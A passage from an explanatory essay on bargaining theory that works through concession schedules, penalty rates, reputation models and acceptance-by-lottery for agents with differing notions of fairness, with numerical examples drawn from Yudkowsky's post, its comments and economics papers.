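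The error can be large. Suppose a buyer wants 100 boxes and values each at $15. Each box costs the seller $5, and the seller considers $10 a fair price, which would give each side a gain of $500. The buyer insists on $8. Under its schedule, the seller offers 50 boxes at that price, which gives the seller $150 and the buyer $350. Since both get less than $500, the offer would be a proper concession if the buyer couldn't get the remaining boxes elsewhere. But if the buyer gets the other 50 from another seller on the same terms, its total gain is $700, which is more than the $500 it would have gained at the fair price, so the first seller has rewarded the behavior it meant to discourage.

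To repair the schedule, the seller has to apply its ceiling to the buyer's final gain. If the buyer can always repeat the purchase next door, an offer of 50 boxes must give the buyer a gain of less than $250, so the price must be above $10. Selling less at a discount then no longer works as a penalty, and the seller should refuse to sell. A good outside option also changes the bargaining problem, because it raises the buyer's payoff if the talks fail.

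Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an explanatory web entry, describes the opposite case. The only person in town selling a used car, which is worth $5,000 to its owner, meets the only person trying to buy one. The buyer has no other seller to go to and so loses whatever this one withholds. Most markets lie between these two cases, and a seller who misjudges the buyer's alternatives will set the ceiling too high or too low.

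### What the protocol needs in practice

Agents that use a schedule must be able to waste value in small amounts, and the available actions may not allow this. In the four-round game, replacing one round of mutual cooperation with mutual defection lowers each agent's score by one point, but no way of playing the four rounds gives A exactly 10 points and B exactly 11. The agents can get these scores on average by using a lottery. Both cooperate throughout with a probability of 45 percent, both defect throughout with a probability of 35 percent, and A cooperates throughout while B defects once with a probability of 20 percent.

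A lottery also works for indivisible goods, such as the car. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a simple version that Yudkowsky proposed for a single offer. If a proposer keeps 6 out of 10 and offers 4 to someone who thinks an even split is fair, that person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5. Both sides must trust the source of randomness, and neither must be able to rerun the lottery after losing.

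A must also commit to leaving wasted value undivided after the schedules meet. When two agents with claims of 55 meet at (35, 35), 30 units are left over, and both would gain by dividing them. If B expects A to reopen the talks at that point, A's ceiling no longer limits what B can get, and B has little reason to moderate its claim. An early comment on the post, about a version of the rule without a penalty, noted that unclaimed gains leave room for further negotiation, where blackmail is possible.

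B must be able to verify all this beforehand, because a schedule that B cannot see or does not believe has no effect on what B claims. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton state the conditions for a related protocol in which agents commit to improving on failed negotiations. Everyone must know that all commitments are credible, for instance because the agents can read each other's source code. The agents must commit independently, and each must know what every outcome is worth to all of them. A concession schedule needs much the same conditions. For example, A can't enforce a ceiling on B's payoff without knowing what that payoff is. Macé and colleagues believe their results would extend to agents with private information if the commitments included conditions for disclosing it.

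Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to agree if nobody has written a concession into it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

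Each principal believes that the other has probably submitted a program that demands its own favorite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on the opposite one. The best choice against such an opponent is a program that always insists, so both principals submit one and no meeting takes place. Each program can read all of the other's code, but neither has an instruction to accept any slot except its principal's favorite.

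## What overclaiming and lenient standards earn against the schedule

In a clarification to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky claims that, under a concession schedule, an agent that adopts a more self-favoring idea of fairness does worse against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, and an agent that adopts a more lenient one does worse in expectation against opponents that might exploit it. He concludes that everyone has an incentive to be fair. The linear model from the previous section is only an illustration, but it is enough to check both claims and see how strong the incentives are.

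### Claiming more against a fixed opponent

A and B again divide a pie of 100. Both use the penalty rate s, and each ends D/(1 − s) below its claim when their claims exceed the pie by D. Suppose that A claims 50 and B claims 50 or more. If B claims one more unit, its shortfall rises by 1/(1 − s), so its payoff changes by

1 − 1/(1 − s) = −s/(1 − s)

For each extra unit B claims, B loses 1 unit at a rate of 0.5 and 0.11 units at a rate of 0.1. A's claim hasn't changed, so A loses the whole 1/(1 − s).

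| B's claim | B's payoff (s = 0.5) | A's payoff (s = 0.5) | B's payoff (s = 0.1) | A's payoff (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | 40 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 48.9 | 38.9 |
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 47.8 | 27.8 |

The first claim therefore holds at any rate above zero, provided the two sides' claims already use up the pie. But the incentive is weak at a low rate. At a rate of 0.1, a designer who wrongly convinces himself that 60 is fair loses only 1.1 and may never notice.

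A loses more than B in every row. Under A's ceiling, B loses s for each unit that A loses, so A always loses 1/s times as much as B. At a rate of 0.1, B can reduce A's payoff by 11.1 by giving up 1.1. An agent that cares only about its own payoff gains nothing from this, but a spiteful one can. Suppose B values each unit that A loses at w. If w is greater than s, B gains from overclaiming, and from every further unit it claims until A has nothing left. At a rate of 0.1, B can claim 95, keep 45 and leave A with 0. A business rival might do the same without malice if A's losses bring it customers.

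A commenter on the post raised this problem using two kinds of agent. "Pirates" harm others whenever they lose nothing by it, and "petty sadists" give up a little of their own payoff to do it. Any positive penalty restrains a pirate, but restraining a petty sadist takes a penalty rate above w, which A may not know. A can limit the damage by refusing to concede all the way down to its fallback. If A refuses every deal that leaves it less than 25, B can make A lose 25 by giving up 2.5 of its own payoff, but has to give up its whole 50 to make A lose any more.

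### Every compatible pair of claims is stable

A higher claim hurts B only when the two claims together exceed the pie. If A claims 40, B can claim 60 without penalty because D is 0. B does best by claiming exactly 60, because it would get less by claiming less and would lose s/(1 − s) for each unit it claimed above 60. Likewise, A does best by claiming 40 if B claims 60. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other pair of claims that adds up to 100.

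Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, introduced a simpler game with the same difficulty. In the Nash demand game, two players name their demands at the same time. Each gets what it demanded if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both get nothing. Any division of the pie is an equilibrium here too, so Nash equilibrium doesn't predict how the players will divide it, as Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) point out in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* The concession schedule changes only what happens when demands conflict, and there are still just as many stable divisions. For example, a player that demands 60 from an opponent demanding 50 gets nothing in the demand game and 40 under schedules with a rate of 0.5.

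So a schedule protects a fair point that agents already share, and it would protect an unfair one equally well. Suppose that everyone in a market expects buyers to get 60 and sellers to get 40. A seller who asks for an equal share by claiming 50 at a rate of 0.5 ends up with 30, which is 10 less than if it had claimed 40. Yudkowsky says that schedules give everyone a reason to obey the "Galactic Schelling Point". A Schelling point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it, and the name jokingly implies that agents everywhere would expect the same standard of fairness. The schedule gives agents a reason to keep to such a standard once they have it, but they have to find it in some other way.

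### How many lenient agents make overclaiming pay

Agents rarely know exactly whom they will meet. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky imagines a population where most agents hold the same fair point, N, but some would accept an exploitative point, N′. He says the slope down from N has to be steep enough that a few such agents don't make it worthwhile for others to skew their own fair point. The required steepness can be calculated from the linear model.

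Suppose that a share ε of the population is lenient and content with 40, while the rest claim 50 and use the rate s. Assume also that an agent always receives its own claim from a lenient one, so that someone who claims 50 gets 50 and someone who claims 60 gets 60. An agent that claims 50 then gets 50 from everybody. If it claims 60 instead, it gains 10 from each lenient agent and loses 10s/(1 − s) against each of the others. Overclaiming pays if

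10ε > 10(1 − ε)s/(1 − s)

which simplifies to ε > s. At a rate of 0.5, more than half the population would have to be lenient, and at a rate of 0.1, more than a tenth. As the rate approaches zero, a single lenient agent is enough. Yudkowsky's comment says the same about the case where destroying value costs nothing.

An overclaimer can do slightly better by setting its penalty rate to zero. Its losses against the strict agents then fall from 10s/(1 − s) to 10s, because it no longer responds to its own shortfall by lowering the other side's payoff further. The condition becomes ε > s/(1 + s), which lowers the threshold from 50 percent to about 33 percent when s = 0.5, but only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent when s = 0.1.

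Flat refusal deters overclaiming more strongly than either. If the strict agents gave nothing to anyone who claimed more than 50, an agent claiming 60 would average 60ε, which would beat 50 only if more than five sixths of the population were lenient.

Agents can also be lenient to different degrees. Suppose 70 percent claim 50, 20 percent settle for 45 and 10 percent settle for 40. Raising a claim increases average earnings as long as the share of agents that would accept the higher claim outright exceeds s. When the rate s is 0.2, the best claim is 55, which 30 percent accept. It earns 50.6 on average, while claims of 50 and 60 both earn 50.0. When s is above 0.3, the best claim is 50.

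When two overclaimers meet and both claim 60 at a rate of 0.5, their claims exceed the pie by 20, and each agent falls 40 short of its claim and gets 20. Yudkowsky notes in the same comment that such a meeting destroys a huge amount of value. In the linear model, this loss doesn't keep overclaiming in check as it spreads. Against an opponent that claims 60, an agent gets 30 if it claims 50 and 20 if it claims 60. Against an opponent that claims 50, it also gets 10 less by claiming 60. The threshold therefore stays at s however many overclaimers there are.

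If 60 percent of agents are lenient and the rest all claim 60, each overclaimer averages 44. An overclaimer that went back to claiming 50 would average 42, so none has a reason to switch. They would all average 50 if nobody overclaimed.

### When a looser standard costs something

The lenient agents in this example average 46 if they split the pie equally when they meet each other. They do better than both the overclaimers and an agent that insists on 50. A lenient agent gets 40 from an opponent that claims 60, whereas a strict agent gets only 30. Yudkowsky's second claim is therefore false if opponents' claims are fixed. It holds only if opponents claim more because they can see that the agent will accept less.

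How many such opportunists does it take? Suppose that a share g of A's opponents sincerely claim 60 whatever A does, and a share r read A's code and claim the most that A accepts outright. The rest claim 50. If A settles for 40 instead of insisting on 50, it gains 10s/(1 − s) against each sincere opponent and loses 10 to each opportunist. The looser standard does worse overall if

r > g·s/(1 − s)

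At a rate of 0.5, leniency is a mistake only if opportunists outnumber sincere opponents. At a rate of 0.1, it is a mistake if there is more than one opportunist for every nine sincere opponents, and A is indifferent at exactly that ratio. A high rate deters overclaiming, but it also makes the loss from insisting on 50 so large that a designer who expects mostly sincere disagreement would prefer to be lenient.

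Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a population with a similar mix. "Obstinate" agents demand a fixed share from everyone, while "sophisticated" agents can recognize an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. Dawid and Dermietzel call the sophisticated agents "responsive" and have them take whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and split equally with one another. In Ellingsen's model, if the size of the pie is certain, evolution favors obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) describes the winning strategy as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting anything smaller. This is the policy of refusing everything below one's fair payoff, with the fair point at 50.

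As Dawid and Dermietzel restate the result, the stable populations are those where more than half the agents obstinately demand 50 and the rest are responsive. This is because a newcomer that demands the whole pie gets 100 from each responsive agent and nothing from the others, so it averages more than 50 only if most agents are responsive. When the environment is noisy enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones ("flexibility attracts greediness", in the words of Ellingsen's earlier abstract), and some negotiations fail.

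Even without that noise, the equal split is fragile, because nothing keeps responsive agents in the minority. As long as everyone demands 50 or adapts, a responsive agent earns exactly as much as a strict one. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds of random pairings. The agents could demand any multiple of a tenth of the pie, copied more successful agents, and occasionally picked a strategy at random. When only obstinate strategies were available, the equal split emerged quickly and lasted.

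When the simulation also included the responsive strategy, the equal split repeatedly broke down. In one typical run, responsive agents became common shortly before round 20,000. By about round 23,000, a few agents that demanded the whole pie had appeared, and they spread quickly. They drove out the responsive agents they were exploiting and then had no one left to make a deal with. Average payoffs fell almost to zero, and the equal split took nearly 10,000 rounds to return. Breakdowns were shorter when agents copied the most successful member of the whole population. With all agents updating at once every 50 rounds, the average payoff was 0.46 out of a possible 0.5 under this rule, compared with 0.30 when agents copied the best of five.

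The same drift could affect agents with concession schedules. If everybody claims 50, an agent that would accept 40 earns as much as one that would not, so lenient agents can spread unnoticed until their share exceeds s. A few opportunists who test what others will accept would help prevent this, since they reduce lenient agents' earnings while such agents are still rare.

### Who pays for the deterrence

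A penalty also reduces the payoff of the agent that imposes it. Suppose that A claims 50, B claims 60, and B's rate is 0.5. The formulas for unequal rates in the previous section give the following payoffs for different values of A's rate.

| A's penalty rate | A's payoff | B's payoff | What B loses by claiming 60 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34.2 | 48.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
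| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

As A's rate rises, both A and B lose, because the two schedules feed back into each other. Once the dispute has begun, A would do best with a rate of 0. The only exception is against an opponent whose own rate is 0. That opponent always allows A 40, so A's penalty doesn't reduce what A gets.

Whether A gets anything in return for this loss depends on what B knew when it chose its claim. If B read A's code first, any positive rate makes 50 B's best claim. No dispute then occurs and A never bears the loss from its penalty, provided that A could commit first. If B instead chose one claim to use against a large population, A's rate had almost no influence on the choice. A would then gain by lowering its own rate and relying on everyone else's. But the others have the same incentive, and as they lower their rates, it takes fewer lenient agents to make overclaiming profitable.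 Deterrence in a large, anonymous market is therefore a public good, which people tend to undersupply because those who don't contribute benefit too.

### Pretending to be obstinate

In the calculations so far, an agent's claim was either sincere or chosen by someone whose code left no doubt about it. When agents cannot read each other's code, a rational agent can pass itself off as a stubborn one. Abreu and Gul (2000) modeled this possibility in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Two players divide a surplus, and both prefer to get their share sooner. With some probability, each player is an obstinate type that always demands a share α, accepts any offer of at least α and rejects everything less. Both players know these probabilities, but neither knows which type the other is. A rational player can make the same demand as an obstinate type and hold out, hoping the other gives in.

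If both players start with incompatible demands, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede. Suppose both demand 60 out of 100, and each loses a fraction r of the value of any deal per month of delay. A player that waits another month instead of conceding loses 40r, because it delays the 40 it could have now. If the other side concedes in that month, the player gains 20, because it gets 60 instead of 40. In equilibrium, the other side concedes with probability 2r a month, which makes the player indifferent between waiting and conceding. If r is 10 percent and one player in a hundred is obstinate, the standoff can last up to 23 months.

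A rational player expects only 40, the amount it would get by conceding at the start, because it is indifferent between conceding then and waiting. Obstinate players do even worse. Together, the two sides lose more than the 20 units in dispute. Patience doesn't help, because two players who are half as impatient hold out for twice as long. For the same pair of claims, concession schedules waste exactly 20 when the penalty rate is 0 and 60 when it is 0.5, but a positive rate gives agents a reason not to make these claims.

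The war of attrition also discourages greed. Abreu and Gul show that a player is in a weaker position the more it demands, the more impatient it is and the less likely it is to be obstinate. If A demands 55, B demands 60 and the two are otherwise alike, B is weaker and has to concede immediately with some probability. This probability is about 40 percent if one player in a hundred is obstinate and about 78 percent if one in a million is, and it approaches 100 percent as obstinate players become rarer still. Equally patient players can thus gain by demanding slightly less than the other side, which pushes them toward an equal split.

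In general, as the probability of obstinacy approaches zero, so does delay. If there are also enough different types to imitate, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their impatience, so a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third. Levin (2006) notes in *Bargaining and Reputation* that this result corresponds to the Nash bargaining solution. After the opening demands, the result doesn't depend on the order or timing of offers, as long as both players can make them frequently. Unlike the concession schedule, the model thus selects a division, but one that favors the more patient player, whether or not anyone considers it fair.

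Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. The results were qualitatively in line with the theory, and participants imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced. The experiments also found some "complementary" types, whose opening demands accommodated those of the obstinate types. Such a population contains both the overclaimers and the lenient agents of the linear model.

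### When backing down is costly

More recent work lets both sides back down after making incompatible demands. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), two players announce demands simultaneously in each period. If the demands conflict, each player either sticks to its own or accepts the other's offer. In the linear version, a player that backs down loses k for each unit by which the two demands exceeded the pie. If both stick, they try again in the next period, when a deal is worth less to them.

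For example, suppose two players are about to agree on 70 for A and 30 for B, k is 1 for both, and waiting a period costs each of them 10 percent. B can raise its demand to 33.2. If A gives in, it gets 66.8 less a cost of 3.2, or 63.6, which is better than the 63 it would get by holding out for the original deal in the next period. B would get 26.8 by backing down and 27 by waiting, so A can expect B to hold firm. A therefore gives in, and the 70 to 30 division does not last. The same maneuver fails against an equal split, because any increase large enough to commit the player who makes it is too large for the other to accept.

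Dutta finds that a range of divisions is possible among players who always avoid outcomes that are worse for both. With equal patience and k equal to 1, either side can get anything from a third to two thirds. If k is 10 for both, the range shrinks to between 47.6 and 52.4 percent. As both costs grow without limit, the only division left is the solution Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which gives the players gains in a fixed proportion. That proportion depends on their patience and on the ratio of their costs, so if B's cost per unit is always twice A's and they are equally patient, B gets two thirds. If the players cannot back down at all, they are playing a repeated Nash demand game, and the number of possible outcomes is again very large.

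In Dutta's model, a player gets better outcomes if it would lose more by backing down. In the linear model, a higher penalty rate makes an agent worse off in every dispute with an opponent that also penalizes. These results are compatible because Dutta's players know each other's potential losses before they make demands, and in equilibrium nobody incurs them. Similarly, a penalty rate doesn't hurt an agent whose opponents read its code and adjust their claims, but it does when opponents have already settled on their claims, which never happens in Dutta's model.

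Other models reach an equal split without any shared idea of fairness. In one by the economist Rasmusen, each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness always carries some risk that the talks break down. The player with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. The only equilibrium is an even division. A concession schedule doesn't have this effect because compatible claims carry no risk of breakdown, so an agent can safely take 60 from an opponent willing to accept 40.

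## Two variants: no penalty, and acceptance by lottery

The penalty in a concession schedule deters overclaiming, but it also lowers the payoffs of two agents who sincerely disagree. In the comments under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule with no penalty. Each side gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In the four-round game, A considers (12, 12) fair and B considers (11, 12⅔) fair, so A gets 11 and B gets 12. Schedules with a rate of 0.5 gave them only about 10.2 and 11.1.

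Armstrong believed that his rule Pareto-dominates the schedule, and called it the best the agents can do if neither may get more than the other considers fair. The linear model supports this, since each agent falls D short of its claim under his rule and D/(1 − s) short under schedules with a positive rate s. If only A uses a penalty, dropping it helps B and makes no difference to A. The rule gives each agent the lower of its payoffs at the two fair points, much as the Pareto meet minimum gives each agent its payoff in the Pareto-efficient outcome it likes least.

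An agent's claim now affects only the other side's payoff. If A claims 50 out of 100, B gets 50 whether it claims 50, 70 or 100, while A gets 50, 30 or nothing, respectively. The rule works only when the claims conflict. If A claimed 40 and B claimed 50, the rule would award 50 to A and 60 to B, a total of 110 when only 100 is available.

So B neither gains nor loses by overclaiming against an opponent that claims 50. If B is unsure what A will claim, overclaiming is the safer choice, because a claim of 100 never earns B less than any other claim and can earn more if A is lenient. If both agents follow this reasoning, both get nothing.

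### Indifferent agents and free threats

A commenter on the post objected that having no incentive to deviate is not enough to make agents comply. When B's payoff is the same whatever happens to A, the usual idea of rationality doesn't determine what B will do, and the commenter thought it prudent to assume that B will do whatever hurts A most. Even a well-meaning B could harm A by accident, because when B is exactly indifferent, a slight error in its utilities or in the agents' communication can change its choice.

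Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie and deters the "pirates" described in the previous section. At a rate of 0.01, B loses 0.1 by claiming 60 instead of 50 against an opponent that claims 50.

Threats are harder to prevent. Another reader pointed out that if A's payoff depends on B's fair point, B can threaten to change its fair point without lowering its own payoff. For example, B could demand that A lower its claim from 50 to 45 and threaten to claim everything otherwise. If A gives in, B can get 55. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A gets 0 and B still gets 50. At a penalty rate of 0.01, B can still reduce A's payoff from 50 to 0 by giving up 0.5 of its own, so the tiny penalty that restrains pirates does very little to prevent threats.

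The reply in the thread was that every system is open to this kind of threat. Even if a coin toss decides which agent dictates the whole outcome, an agent can promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promises the same, and a harsher one otherwise. A protects itself by ignoring such threats and letting B see in its code that it will. One commenter concluded that a penalty of zero seems optimal for agents with this commitment. But the commitment only removes B's reason to make threats. It doesn't stop a pirate, who wants nothing from A, or an agent that overclaims in the hope of meeting someone lenient.

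### How small the penalty can be

The reader who replaced the list of outcomes with a ceiling function noticed that both agents would want to flatten the function, because lower rates leave both better off when their claims conflict. If both keep cutting their rates, each ends up with almost exactly what the other thinks fair.

Another commenter expected the same result from sufficiently intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures. The commenter called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. In this view, agents need larger penalties only when they trust each other less.

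This argument assumes that the claims stay the same as the rates fall. Yudkowsky replied that the slope must also deter overclaiming, which in the linear model requires a rate above the share of lenient agents. If B reads A's code before choosing a claim, any positive rate is enough. So the commenters are right about fully transparent agents, except that the rate must stay above zero.

The last step isn't worth taking. If 2 percent of agents are lenient, a penalty rate of 0.03 makes overclaiming unprofitable. Two sincere agents who both claim 55 then lose 10.3 each, compared with 10 under Armstrong's rule. Small penalties add very little to the losses from honest disagreements, and the larger losses come from the higher penalties needed when many agents are lenient.

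### Giving the waste to a third party

Even without a penalty, if agents A and B both claim 55, they get 45 each and leave 10 unused. One commenter proposed that a third agent, Charlie, should collect the unused 10. In turn, A would collect what is left over from B's disputes with Charlie, and B would collect what is left over from A's, so all three have a reason to join, and together they waste nothing.

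However, Charlie profits when A and B disagree. If B raises its claim from 55 to 65, B still gets 45, but A's payoff falls to 35 and Charlie's rises to 20. Charlie can use some of its gain to bribe B to do this. The commenter suggested that if bribes are possible but hard to hide, the agents' payoffs should fall by just enough to cancel out the bribe.

In the linear model, for each extra unit that B claims, B loses s/(1 − s) and Charlie collects another (1 + s)/(1 − s). If Charlie can secretly pass a fraction t of that back to B, the penalty rate s must exceed t/(1 − t) to prevent bribery. That threshold is 0.11 when t is a tenth and 1 when t is a half, but the schedules never meet at a rate that high. Where bribes are easy, the commenter proposed adding more agents until bribery becomes impractical. The arrangement also needs someone outside each deal to collect the waste, so it fails if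 everyone has to make a deal together.

### Accepting an unfair offer by lottery

Armstrong's rule and the schedule both need outcomes in which some of the value goes to waste. Often, though, an agent can only accept or reject an offer. It can then accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects to get less than it would from a fair offer.

Let y be what B would get from its own proposal, f what A thinks is fair for B, and d what B gets if A refuses. If A accepts with probability p, B expects py + (1 − p)d. This is less than f if

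p < (f − d)/(y − d)

A commenter on the 2013 post gave an example with the post's original numbers. A thinks (12, 12) is fair, B proposes (11, 13), and the fallback is (8, 8). The limit on A's acceptance probability is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 0.8. If A accepts with this probability, B expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the deal A considers fair. A expects 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4. If B's proposal is corrected to the feasible (11, 12⅔), the limit rises to 6/7 and A expects about 10.6.

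If A accepts with a probability of exactly 0.8, B is indifferent, as it is under Armstrong's rule. A follow-up comment suggested giving the other side slightly less than one considers fair. At a probability of 0.79, B expects 11.95 and A expects 10.37, so this margin lowers A's expected payoff by only 0.03.

Yudkowsky later used the method in a novel, in a scene that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes. The characters divide 12 units and get nothing if they disagree. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, a responder who considers 6 fair accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6, and the responder expects about 4.3. For an 8:4 split, the responder accepts with a probability below 6/8, by a slightly larger margin, so the proposer expects less from the greedier offer.

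Arbital, in an entry that Yudkowsky last updated in August 2016, gives a formula with this growing margin. When a proposer offers q out of $10 and an even split is fair, the responder accepts any smaller offer with probability

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

An exponent of 1 would leave the proposer expecting exactly $5 from every offer, and the extra 0.01 makes that expectation fall very slightly as the offer gets worse. By Arbital's figures, an offer of $4 has about an 83 percent chance of acceptance, which gives the proposer $4.98 and the responder $3.32 on average. A proposer who offers only $1 still expects $4.97, while the responder expects $0.55. The proposer can therefore cost the responder $4.45 by giving up three cents, and any tiny penalty has this weakness.

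The curve must be steeper if some responders are "doves", who accept low offers readily. Arbital considers responders who accept $3 with a probability of 70 percent, so that a proposer expects $4.90 from them. If doves accept the same offer 90 percent of the time, the proposer expects $6.30 from them, and offering $3 pays once more than one responder in 14 is a dove. Under the formula above, about one in 80 would be enough. If a fifth of all responders are doves, the others only have to lower their acceptance of $3 offers from 70 percent to just under 67 percent to fix this.

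A proposer can use a lottery too. If a responder's code accepts nothing below $9, the proposer should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55 percent, so that the responder's expected payoff is no more than $5.

As a group, people playing the ultimatum game behave similarly to a responder who accepts by lottery. Arbital lists acceptance rates of 96 percent for an offer of $5, 79 percent for $4 and 45 percent for $3. These offers would earn a proposer $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 on average. The proposer's expected payoff is the same whether one responder accepts $4 with 79 percent probability or 79 percent of responders always accept it. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, accepted $4 about 92 percent of the time. A proposer who knew this would gain by offering them $4, which earns $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for an even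 split.

### Choosing the acceptance curve

Under a simpler rule, A accepts an offer of a fraction x of the pie with probability x. B's expected share is then x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. B therefore does best by proposing an even split, as under the lottery, but both agents get much less.

| A's share of 100 | Lottery: A accepts just under | A expects | B expects | Simple rule: A accepts | A expects | B expects |
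|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | always accepts | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 83% | 33.3 | 50 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 50 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The simple rule rejects even a fair offer half the time. A modified version could accept every offer of at least 50, but it would still destroy more than half the pie on average whenever the offer is lower. The rule's one advantage is that it punishes extreme demands heavily, since a proposer who tries to keep 90 gets only 9 on average.

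Responders can also design a curve to try to get more than half. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who commits first shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of its share. The proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds, which the responder accepts with probability 4/9. Out of $10, the proposer expects $1.48 and the responder $2.96, so the responder gets less than the $5 from an even split even when the proposer gives in completely. A less wasteful curve could still favor the responder, but another commenter replied that an ideal opponent would answer with an offer, or a lottery over offers, that kept the responder's expectation below $5.

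To set the lottery's odds, the buyer also needs an accurate value for the seller's fallback. The used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and, in Arbital's example, $8,000 to the buyer. If the buyer thinks $6,500 is fair and the seller asks for $7,000, the seller would gain $2,000 instead of $1,500, so the buyer accepts with a probability just under 75 percent to keep the seller's expected gain below $1,500. But if somebody else will pay $6,000 for the car, the seller gains $1,000 even when the buyer refuses, and can expect to gain about $1,750 by asking for $7,000. If the buyer still considers $6,500 fair, the correct limit on the probability of acceptance is (1,500 − 1,000)/(2,000 − 1,000), or 50 percent.

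### The three rules compared

Suppose that A considers 50 out of 100 fair, B demands 55, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Schedules with s = 0.1 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 6.1 |
| Lottery | 40.9 | just under 50 | 9.1 |

The lottery wastes the most because a refusal destroys everything, including A's own share. To lower B's expected payoff from 55 to 50, A has to refuse one time in 11, which also lowers A's expected payoff from 45 to 40.9. If A refused often enough to lower B's expected payoff to 49.4, as the schedules do, A would expect about 40.5.

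The order can change when demands are more extreme. If B claims 95, schedules with a rate of 0.1 leave A with nothing, while a lottery still gives A an expected 2.6. In this example, A does better with the lottery whenever B claims more than 90. When the rate is 0.5, the lottery is better for A at any claim above 50. A deal is always possible under the lottery, because the chance of acceptance falls toward one half but stays above it.

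The payoffs also depend on who makes the offer. If A proposes an even split and B, who thinks 45 is fair for A, responds with a lottery, B accepts with a probability just under 90 percent, and each expects about 45. Whichever agent proposes gets roughly what the other considers fair for it, and the responder bears the loss from refusals, so both agents would rather propose than respond. Schedules don't have this asymmetry, because both sides submit theirs beforehand.

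A should therefore prefer no penalty or a low one for a disagreement of this size when part of the value can be wasted in small, verifiable amounts. The lottery requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it suits indivisible goods, final offers and agents whose designers gave them no way to agree on a worse deal. But A also needs to know B's attitude to risk to set the odds. If B's utility is the square root of its money, a chance of refusal just above 4.7 percent, rather than 9.1 percent, is enough to deter the demand for 55.

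### When the proposer can try again

The lottery formula assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. Suppose instead that A accepts a 9:1 offer about half the time, and B responds to a refusal by offering 5:5. B gets 9 half the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of 7, while A averages only 3. B loses nothing by trying the unfair offer first, since it still gets 5 if A refuses.

A does worse if it treats each new offer as a separate game. B can start at 9:1 and improve its offer by one unit after each refusal, until it reaches 5:5. If A accepts each offer with the highest probability its policy allows (5/9, 5/8, 5/7 and 5/6 before the even split), B expects 8.3 and A expects 1.7. They always reach a deal, so each refusal only reduces the share B can ask for by one unit.

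A has used the wrong value for B's fallback, d. If B will offer an even split after A refuses the 9:1 offer, refusal leaves B with 5. So d is 5 instead of 0, and the limit is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0. A should never accept an unfair offer from a proposer who will follow a refusal with a fair one.

One proposed repair is for A to commit, after its first refusal, to rejecting every later unfair offer. This stops B from lowering its demand one unit at a time, but B can still go directly from 9:1 to 5:5, because the second offer is fair. Another is for A to refuse the first offer from such a proposer outright, explain the policy, and roll the die only on an offer that both sides treat as final. A could also haggle as usual, making counteroffers tilted in its own favor, and use the lottery only once B stops improving its offer. Either use of the lottery works only if a failed roll really ends the talks.

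Under the rules in between, the more often A accepts 9:1, the less often it can accept a later even split. If A accepts 9:1 with probability p₁ and a later 5:5 with probability p₂, B expects 9p₁ + 5(1 − p₁)p₂, which must not exceed 5. If p₁ is one half, p₂ can be at most 20 percent. If p₁ is zero, A can accept the even split every time. A lottery on a final 9:1 offer is worth at most 0.56 to A, so refusing outright is better if the chance that B returns with an even split is above 11 percent. A lottery on a 6:4 offer is worth up to 3.3 to A, so that chance would have to be above two thirds.

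But a proposer may have an innocent reason for making a better second offer. Suppose the seller of the car asks for $7,000, the buyer's roll results in a refusal, and the seller tries another buyer, who backs out. The seller returns and asks for $6,500, the price the first buyer considered fair all along. A buyer committed to final refusals has to turn this down, and each side loses a gain of $1,500. The same happens if either side learns something new about the car's value after the first offer. If the buyer makes exceptions for sellers who give a good reason, every seller will give one. An exception is safe only if the buyer can check the reason and the seller couldn't have arranged it. Neither condition is easy to meet, and I know of no rule that allows all the innocent deals without also letting some proposers try twice.

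### Dice that the other side can check

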